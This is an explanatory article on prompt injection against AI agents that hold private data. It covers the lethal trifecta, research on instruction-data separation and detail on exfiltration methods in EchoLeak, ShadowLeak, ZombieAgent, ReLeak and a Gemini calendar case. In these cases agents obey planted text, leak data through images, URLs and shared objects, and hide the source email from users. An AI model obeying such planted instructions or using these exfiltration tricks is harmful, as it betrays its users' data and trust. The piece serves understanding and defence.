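# Prompt injection against AI agents that handle private data

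## What is prompt injection, and why does it threaten agents that hold private data?

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model acts on it as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. An email or a comment on a web page can be enough, so the attacker needs no password or malicious program. A successful attack on an application that only answers questions usually produces a wrong or embarrassing answer, but if the application can open a person's mail and send messages, the attack can send that person's private data to a stranger.

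### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its makers train it to follow instructions in ordinary language. The context is all the text the model processes at one time: the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the software has fetched. The software joins these into a single sequence of tokens. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only special marker tokens separate the parts, and models do not reliably treat these markers as boundaries.

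A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to do something like open a mailbox. The developer gives the model a list of tools, and to use one, the model writes a request called a tool call, which specifies details such as which folder to open or whom to write to. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way so that it can work through a task in several steps. In the usual design, as Hofer and colleagues describe it, the agent starts with the system message and the user's task, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats the cycle until it finishes or reaches a stopping condition.

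Each round of that cycle can bring in text that the user has never seen. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that input and output filters protect a model that answers a single question, but that every feature that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit. Filters probably protect chatbots less well than Chu suggests, since people do get past them, but the point about agents holds. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), text planted in an agent's context can change which tool the model calls, what values it passes to the tool, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

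### An inbox assistant

In an invented example, an assistant has tools to read its user's inbox, open web pages, and send mail from the user's address. Every morning the user asks it to summarise the unread messages.

A stranger sends an email to a user whose AI assistant manages their inbox. Most of the email looks like a routine question about an invoice, but in one paragraph the stranger asks any AI assistant handling the mailbox to find the latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. When the assistant calls its mail-reading tool, the software places that paragraph in the model's context along with everything else. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it uses its next tool call to find the statement and the one after that to send it. The user then gets a summary of their mail, which may not mention the stranger. The stranger didn't need to break into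 the account, because the user had already given the assistant permission to read and send mail.

AI companies describe their own products in similar terms. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight email, which leads the agent to send the user's bank statements to an attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports a demonstration against Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a second model to look for attacks, and it found one that worked by email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted message and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the finding to train a more resistant version of the agent.

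### How the attack got its name

The first public demonstrations of prompt injection were pranks. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued that this was a security hole and proposed calling it prompt injection. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection".

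Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless web application pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Developers building on GPT-3 similarly pasted a stranger's text onto the end of their own instructions. Within days, Twitter users exploited this in a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Willison recorded that they got it to disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

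In all these cases the attacker was talking to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the attacker never touches the application and instead leaves text where it will look. The researchers built a mock assistant, similar to the one above, that could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and save notes to a memory. In one test, a planted email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the same instructions, which would then act on any similar assistant reading their mail. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text to its memory. After the researchers reset the session, the user asked about the last conversation and the instructions took effect again. The mock assistant ran on prepared content and touched no real systems, but the researchers also misdirected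 Microsoft's Bing Chat with text hidden in a web page. These tests showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it would.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could be as crude as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, while the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, with a plausible business reason for every step. Models have also become much harder to fool. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a public challenge from June 2026 in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant and extract a secret from it. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with explicit rules against acting on the contents of email, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison was impressed, but would still not let such a system do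 anything irreversible, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Who writes the text, and who is harmed

Goodside's translation trick is direct prompt injection. *AgentVisor* (2026) defines it by the attacker's position: the attacker acts as the user and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. This usually harms the developer, like the startup whose bot began issuing threats. In indirect prompt injection, the user's request is innocent, but the agent reads hostile text written by an outsider, and this harms the user. The stranger's email to the inbox assistant is an example. Nearly every attack that steals private data from an agent is also indirect, because users seldom need to trick an assistant into showing them their own mail.

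Greshake and colleagues mention a case that fits neither description neatly. A user copies a passage from a web page and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that the page's owner has inserted instructions into the copied text. Although the user submits the instructions, an outsider wrote them and the user is the victim, so when deciding who needs protection, this case belongs with the stranger's email.

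Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user is the one trying to make the model produce material its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The user writes the prompt and gets what they asked for, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that in many cases it is unclear who the victim is.

The security organisation OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of risks in AI applications, instead counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. This is partly reasonable, because both attacks work by feeding a model carefully chosen words, and an attacker can combine them. For example, Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a practical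 reason to keep the terms separate. Developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give out a recipe for napalm conclude that it is an embarrassment for the model vendor and doesn't concern them, but it does if they have built an inbox assistant. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also separates the terms, based on the attacker's aim, which is to take over the application's task in prompt injection and to get forbidden content out of the model in jailbreaking.

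### The confused deputy

The inbox assistant was allowed to send mail, but the stranger had no right to the bank statement. Computer security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company's engineers had given it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One customer typed in the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

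No line of the compiler's code was wrong. Hardy thought the trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A customer could then pass the compiler only files that the customer was already allowed to change.

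The inbox assistant is a close parallel, because it uses its own authority to act on a stranger's words. The comparison also shifts attention from the email's wording, which an attacker can vary endlessly, to the permissions that make the email dangerous.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler fails when it comes to fixing the fault. The compiler followed fixed rules, which the engineers could change once they understood the fault. A language model weighs conflicting instructions by what *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes as learned heuristics, not hard constraints. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, developers can make an attack less likely and limit its damage,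 but should not expect to rule it out as they can with SQL injection.

### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an agent that may be misled is at risk of data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have created), and a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data to the attacker. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it, and an outbound channel is any route by which data can leave.

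The inbox assistant has the whole trifecta. Its mail-reading tool alone provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone who knows the user's email address can send them a message. The sending tool is an obvious outbound channel, and the web tool is a less obvious one. To open a page, the assistant has to send the page's URL to a server, and an attacker who owns the server can read anything the assistant has put in the URL. Removing the sending tool would therefore leave the trifecta intact. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul used web browsing alone to extract a user's name, home city and employer from the Claude chat product, through a gap that Anthropic has since closed.

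OpenAI uses a looser scheme, in which an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the agent) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Private data is not a separate condition, so the scheme is less precise about theft but covers harms that the trifecta leaves out, such as the resignation letter. That attack required a planted email and the ability to send email, and it leaked no secrets.

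Some attackers want to influence a decision rather than steal data, so prompt injection can corrupt the answers of even an agent that holds no private data. David C describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV instructing a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a landlord plants text in an apartment listing so that an AI researching apartments for a user recommends it regardless of the user's preferences.

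An agent can still do a lot of damage after its outbound channel is removed. If misled, it might delete files, if it has the tools, or save the attacker's instructions to its memory. Greshake and colleagues also list false summaries and hidden emails, so an inbox assistant that could only read might still leave a bank's fraud warning out of the morning summary. It can also be hard to tell whether the channel is gone. In one of their Bing Chat sessions, a researcher playing a journalist gave the chatbot a name, and the chatbot replied with a link and a code made from that name, urging the journalist to open the link and enter the code. A user who did so would have sent the data out themselves. Willison therefore counts a clickable link as an outbound channel.

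If an agent reads no untrusted content, an outsider has nowhere to plant instructions, so indirect injection is impossible. The agent's own user can still misuse it, and it can still make mistakes. Willison treats agents that delete the wrong files or wipe a company's live database as a safety problem distinct from prompt injection. An inbox assistant could similarly send a bank statement to the wrong contact without being attacked. But an assistant that reads incoming mail from the public is always exposed to indirect injection, because most of what it reads is untrusted.

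## Why does a model obey instructions hidden in the text it reads?

A model obeys hidden instructions because they reach it in the same form as its user's request, and because its makers trained it to follow written instructions. It has also learned to give some parts of its context more authority than others, but no code enforces this.

### One sequence of tokens

When the inbox assistant opens the stranger's email, the email joins the system message and the user's request in a single sequence of tokens, separated only by markers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out that the model uses the same function to embed every token. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether the user or the stranger wrote it, so only the markers, the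 word's position and the surrounding text can indicate who wrote it.

The model next combines these numbers through a process called attention. At each layer, it updates its representation of a position by adding up information from the tokens so far, giving some more weight than others. Pant and colleagues split the sum by origin:

update = Σ (weight × information) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × information) over untrusted tokens

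The assistant's instructions and the email it reads both affect which token the model chooses next, and that token may begin a tool call. Giving the email zero weight would remove its influence, but then the assistant couldn't summarise it.

An agent rereads its context at every step, usually including all the earlier tool results, so an attack that enters early is read more times. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. In four-step tasks with no added defence, attacks that entered in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for the second round and 5.88% for the third. Part of this gap may exist because different tasks expose the agent to attacks at different points.

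### What the markers do

Developers train models to rank the system message above the user, and the user above anything a tool returns. But they also train models to be helpful, which mostly means following instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) notes that in models built this way, an instruction can occur anywhere in the input. When a tool returns an email that contains a command, the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to rank tool output last.

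Cues about a text's structure help models resist hidden instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models web pages containing planted instructions. The models complied up to 8% of the time when they saw a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role markers affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, such as user and tool result, and trained a probe (a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers) to tell which marker was present. Since the words never changed, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. The researchers then labelled real users' messages as tool results. In four open models,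 the probe still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool, so sounding like a user affected the models' internal representation of the text more than its label did.

This confusion predicted whether attacks would succeed in stealing data. Ye and colleagues planted a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of resemblance to user text, and 70% when it scored highest. A jailbreak experiment gives better evidence that the confusion causes attacks to succeed. Forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers had another model rewrite the same argument in a different style. The probe results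 come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish roles better.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after. In a parameterised query, the developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database fixes the command's structure before it fills in the blank, so it can't treat the visitor's text as an instruction. Similarly, software can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor won't run anything stored there.

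David C argues in the National Cyber Security Centre's article that these fixes work because a database carries out instructions but only stores or looks up data, so engineers can put a barrier between the two. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. A prompt with a labelled slot for the email may look much like a parameterised query, but the label is just more text that the model predicts from.

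A strict barrier between instructions and data is also hard to define because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a notice from the landlord and do what it says. A database never needs to execute the contents of a customer's address field, but an assistant that could never act on instructions in a document would be much less useful.

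David C worries that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites used databases and few were protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and prompt injection may have no complete fix.

### Measuring the separation

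Zverev and colleagues measured how well models keep instructions and data apart, using harmless questions instead of attacks. In one test item, the model has to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch. The paragraph ends with an unrelated request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly carried out the request instead of analysing it as part of the paragraph.

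The researchers built 9,160 such items and ran each one twice, with the extra question once among the instructions and once in the data. The separation score counts only the items where the model answered the question when it was an instruction:

separation score = items answered only as an instruction ÷ all items answered as an instruction

A perfect model would score 100%. Without special precautions, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and more capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The researchers suspect that weaker models scored well because they couldn't manage two tasks at once. The best scorer, Gemma-2B, answered the extra question only 36.7% of the time even when the question was a proper instruction.

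The test was a little unfair because it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. Telling GPT-4 which block was data raised its score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test items. Further training raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also partly taught them to ignore instructions in general, so they answered only 50.0% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

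The figures are now out of date, but the trade-off remains a problem for anyone designing a defence. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a change in architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) takes up that idea by trying to build the separation into the model itself, and tests it on the same 9,160 items.

### Noticing an attack without resisting it

A model might obey planted text because its internal state doesn't reflect the attack, or it might obey even though its internal state does. In August 2026, Dong, Liu and colleagues reported many cases of the second kind in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They ran eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, through AgentDojo tasks and recorded each model's internal state just before the first token of every response. They then trained a probe to tell from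 that state whether the latest tool result contained an attack.

The researchers tested the probes on kinds of task, attack and system message that were not in the training data. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case with an attack higher than a random case without one, so guessing would give 0.5. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the same test cases, but untrained probes averaged only 0.46 to 0.59. In the two models they checked, the signal was already present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

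The signal often failed to affect what the model did. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which the probe had correctly detected an attack on Qwen3-8B, a small model. In 47.0% of these steps, the model's written reasoning mentioned the risk but its action didn't defend against it. In 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. Only in the remaining 22.1% did the model both decide to defend against the attack and act safely. Qwen3-8B was the most easily fooled of the eight models, so these proportions probably overstate the problem for stronger ones.

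These results are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, because a model's internal state can reflect that a tool result contains a command while the model still treats that command as if it had a user's authority.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such probes. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tried five ways of reading internal signals on two other open models. Their version of Dong and colleagues' probe scored only 0.836 and 0.683, though some of the drop may be because they adapted every method to a single prompt format.

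Gupta and Tembey also scored detectors separately on successful and failed attacks. On their Qwen model, a detector trained to spot whether an attack was present scored 0.898 on failed attacks but 0.637 on successful ones. Another detector, which measured how far the model's attention had moved from the user's request to the planted text, scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. Blatant attacks may be easy both to detect and to refuse. If so, a detector can have a good average score while missing many of the attacks that succeed.

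### Planted text that gives no order

A model that never followed instructions in emails could still be misled by false information in them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which planted text passes for data that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of a message's sender.

Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to send a report to the address that a colleague has just supplied. The stranger sends an email whose body imitates the record of a second email, apparently from the colleague, that gives the stranger's address. The mail tool correctly returns one message from the stranger, but the model mistakes it for two and sends the report to the stranger. Because the model has followed the user's instructions, the attack would not be detected by a defence that looks for commands in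 the email or checks that the agent is still doing the user's task.

Strict parsing would prevent this. An SQL attacker has to reproduce the database's punctuation exactly, because its parser follows fixed rules, and developers can block the attack by neutralising a few characters. Language models interpret punctuation more loosely. When Choi and colleagues forged records with punctuation that a parser would reject, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still accepted the false data in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases.

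When GPT-5.2 ran as an agent on AgentDojo, its resistance to planted instructions did not carry over to planted data. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, and planted data in 49.1% of 108. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a commercial-style filter, caught about a third of the instructions and none of the data. The comparison somewhat favours the planted-data attack, because AgentDojo's instruction attacks date from 2024 and developers have had time to train models against them.

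The researchers also reproduced the fault in real products. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each mistook a stranger's comment on a software project for advice from one of its maintainers, and proposed to run the stranger's command. They asked the user for approval first, but justified the command by saying a maintainer had recommended it. Three browsing agents numbered the items on a page in a predictable order, so an attacker could forge an entry that led them to click the wrong button. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted that attack because it gave the items random labels. Random labels work well where data comes in named fields, but they can't protect ordinary prose.

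### Is the weakness permanent?

The dispute is about whether training can make the failure rate small enough to ignore. Hardly anyone involved expects the model alone to guarantee that it will never obey hidden instructions.

Pant and colleagues argue mathematically that the weakness is permanent. If a piece of the model's internal representation is equally likely to have come from a trusted or an untrusted source, the best possible guess about which one has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV measures how different the representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. Untrusted text also feeds into the model's decisions, and finite training can't cover every way of encoding a message. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means,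 and not on how an attacker encodes it.

The proof supports less than it may seem to. Overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the deeper representations that also reflect markers and surrounding text. They put no minimum on the error, so the failure rate could be as low as one in a billion. A model that obeyed every stranger equally, however the stranger encoded the request, would satisfy their security property, so the property isn't quite resistance to prompt injection. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which separate software decides which tool calls to allow.

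Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian make a better argument that the problem is permanent, which HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* summarises. An attacker can invent circumstances that make a forbidden data transfer look legitimate, and rules strict enough to stop this will also block some legitimate transfers. This would remain true even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly. Fraudsters exploit the same difficulty in people, even though people can easily tell an order from their employer apart from a letter.

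The best counterargument is that failure rates differ enormously between models that share the basic design. In runs where Dong and colleagues' agents encountered planted text, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 0.4% against GLM-5.2. Both models read a single sequence of tokens, so that design alone doesn't determine the rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar spread among newer commercial models, with attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeding 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that prevention is impossible in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI offers no firm guarantee, but is optimistic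 that repeatedly finding attacks and retraining against them will reduce the risk.

Ye and colleagues reply that this kind of training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, so developers have to anticipate each new one. It can also make a model suspicious of legitimate requests, such as a user's own instruction to upload a file. GPT-5.2's results support the first point. Its failure rate was close to negligible for planted instructions but about one in two for planted data, and an attacker can use either. Training can probably ensure that familiar attacks rarely succeed, but that is little evidence of how a model will handle new kinds. David C advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

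## How does one planted message lead to stolen data?

An attack must complete four stages to steal data through one planted message. The message reaches the model's context (delivery), the model acts on it (takeover), the agent obtains private data (collection), and the data reaches a place where the attacker can read it (exfiltration).

| Stage | What happens with the inbox assistant | What has to go wrong |
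|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The mail tool returns the stranger's email with the others | The software places an outsider's text in the model's context |
| Takeover | The model treats the planted paragraph as part of its task | Filters miss the paragraph, and the model follows it |
| Collection | The assistant finds the bank statement | The agent can reach private data while working on an outsider's text |
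| Exfiltration | The assistant sends the statement to the stranger | The software carries out a request that takes the data outside |

Delivery, collection and exfiltration correspond to untrusted content, private data and an outbound channel, the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The developer decides on all three when designing the application. Takeover depends on how the model behaves in a given run, which the developer can influence but not guarantee.

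### EchoLeak, from the email to the outgoing request

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email the employee. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

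Getting an email into the mailbox was easy, but getting it into the model's context was harder because Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to the question. An email about one subject would seldom be retrieved, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on common office subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated their instructions in each section. Retrieval systems often split a long document into pieces and search them separately, so a question on any of these subjects could retrieve a piece containing the instructions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

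EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only had to use the product normally. The employee had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, but never had to open it.

Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee, without mentioning AI. Ravia argues that such an email is inherently hard to detect because it reads like a request from one person to another.

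The attacker could collect data without a break-in or extra permission because Copilot, to answer the employee's question, had already put internal documents into the same context as the email. The planted instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in that context. The attacker could obtain anything there, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's files. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company determined what happened to data from inside it. Ravia compares Copilot to a program with high privileges that a less privileged program exploits, which is the confused deputy problem again.

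Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers used its answer to the employee to get the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into formatted text, links and images. The researchers first had Copilot include a link to their own server, with the stolen data written into the link's address. Microsoft had a filter to remove external links, but Markdown has more than one way to write a link and the filter recognised only the usual one. At this stage, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

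The researchers replaced the link with an image so that no click was needed. A browser loads images automatically, sending each image's full address to the server that hosts it. Microsoft also protected against this with a Content-Security-Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load content. The researchers' server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft services were, and some of these will fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then found a preview service in Teams that didn't require this. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the researchers' server with the data in the address.

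The last protection was Copilot's source citations, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The researchers added an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

The link filter and the image policy failed for similar reasons. The filter checked for the common link notation, and the policy checked the first server that the browser contacts. These usually accompany a leak, but the attackers could change both without changing where the data ended up.

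Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, reports that Microsoft completed its fix in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to the case study, Copilot began to strip images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in some situations.

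The official entry in the public catalogue of software flaws followed on 11 June. Its one-sentence description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as an AI command injection, close to the name Jonathan Cefalu used in 2022. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

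Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to get data out of a production system. Ravia's claim is narrower and more accurate. Others had already shown attacks that got data out of AI products, but those attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could get only certain data.

Reddy and Gujral expected that labelling outside text as untrusted would hinder the takeover but not reliably prevent the leak, while a stricter limit on where the browser may load images would prevent it. They ran no experiments, but later events support their emphasis on stopping data from leaving.

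On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that resembled a routine business requirement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways out:

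- Copilot put data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image and passed the data on.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address, and a Microsoft background service that processes new files visited the address.
- Copilot ran code in a supposedly isolated environment, and the code got around the network restrictions and contacted an outside server directly.

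In the first two, as in EchoLeak's Teams relay, a Microsoft server made the final request, so the browser's image policy did not apply. Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

### Images, web requests, messages and shared objects

Most outbound channels are ordinary product features. An image that loads automatically is useful to attackers because the user doesn't have to do anything and may see nothing. *Windsurf*, a report by the security blog Embrace The Red on a code editor with a built-in agent, notes that an attacker can shrink the image to a single transparent pixel.

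A web request can carry data in its address even when it doesn't load an image, which is why the inbox assistant's web tool counted as an outbound channel. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, so an attacker can collect the data from the site's log.

Blocking web traffic may not be enough to prevent data theft. Before a computer contacts a site, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), and an attacker who runs a domain can see the names looked up within it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that data hidden in these names gets through many controls that stop ordinary web requests.

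Messages are the most obvious channel, and developers often require the user's approval before an agent sends one to a stranger. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, made an exception for messages to the user's own inbox. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how this exception exposed data in May 2026, although sending users their own data seems harmless. The messages could contain external images, so data leaked as soon as the user opened a message. The agent could also get passwordless download links to the user's stored files, and leaking a link gave the attacker the whole file.

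A shared object is anything that the agent can write to and the attacker can read, such as a document, a calendar entry or a comment on a public project. The agent writes the data to the object and the attacker reads it there through the hosting service, so the agent never contacts the attacker's server. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* cites a case in which an agent posted the contents of private emails as a public comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

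The security company Miggo disclosed a calendar version of this flaw in Google's Gemini assistant in January 2026. The attacker sent the victim a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, which led it to read the invitation along with the other entries. Gemini then summarised the victim's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event.

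The invitation and the new event were both normal uses of a calendar, so the attack involved no suspicious website or file. Creating an event changes the user's own calendar, but it can also reveal data to anyone else who can see that calendar. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

### The contest over web addresses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to let their agents open web pages without letting them send data in the address. Three attacks published between September 2025 and July 2026 show why this is difficult.

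*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that writes reports and can search the web and the user's Gmail. Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in another message, added them to a web address supplied by the attacker, and opened that web address.

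Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data, and it searched online for unfamiliar web addresses instead of opening them. Later versions of the attack got the agent to open the page, but sometimes without the data. The version that worked had the agent first encode the data, supposedly for security, as a string of characters that looked meaningless. The model did the encoding before it passed the request to the software that opens pages, so any check at that point would not have found a name or address. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

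In EchoLeak the victim's browser made the first outgoing request, but in ShadowLeak all the traffic came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers and network would have seen nothing unusual. ChatGPT had a list of trusted sites for images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

OpenAI also adopted a stricter rule that ChatGPT could open an address only in the exact form it had received. The model could no longer add a name to the end or fill in a blank, even if told to, which stopped any attack that relied on writing data into an address.

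On 26 September 2025, Radware reported a way around the rule. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email listed a separate web address for each letter, each digit and a space. ChatGPT found the private data and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses in order. It didn't break the rule because it never altered an address, but the attacker could read the data from the server's log.

To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate web address for each letter and digit at each position in the text. Ten positions need 36 × 10 = 360 addresses, which fit easily into an email. Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could spread the attack by sending the same message to them. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

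OpenAI has since described a check called Safe Url, which it says is designed to detect when an agent would send a third party something it had learned in the conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. This is the right thing to check, but the software must do more than look for private text in an address, because none of ZombieAgent's addresses contained any.

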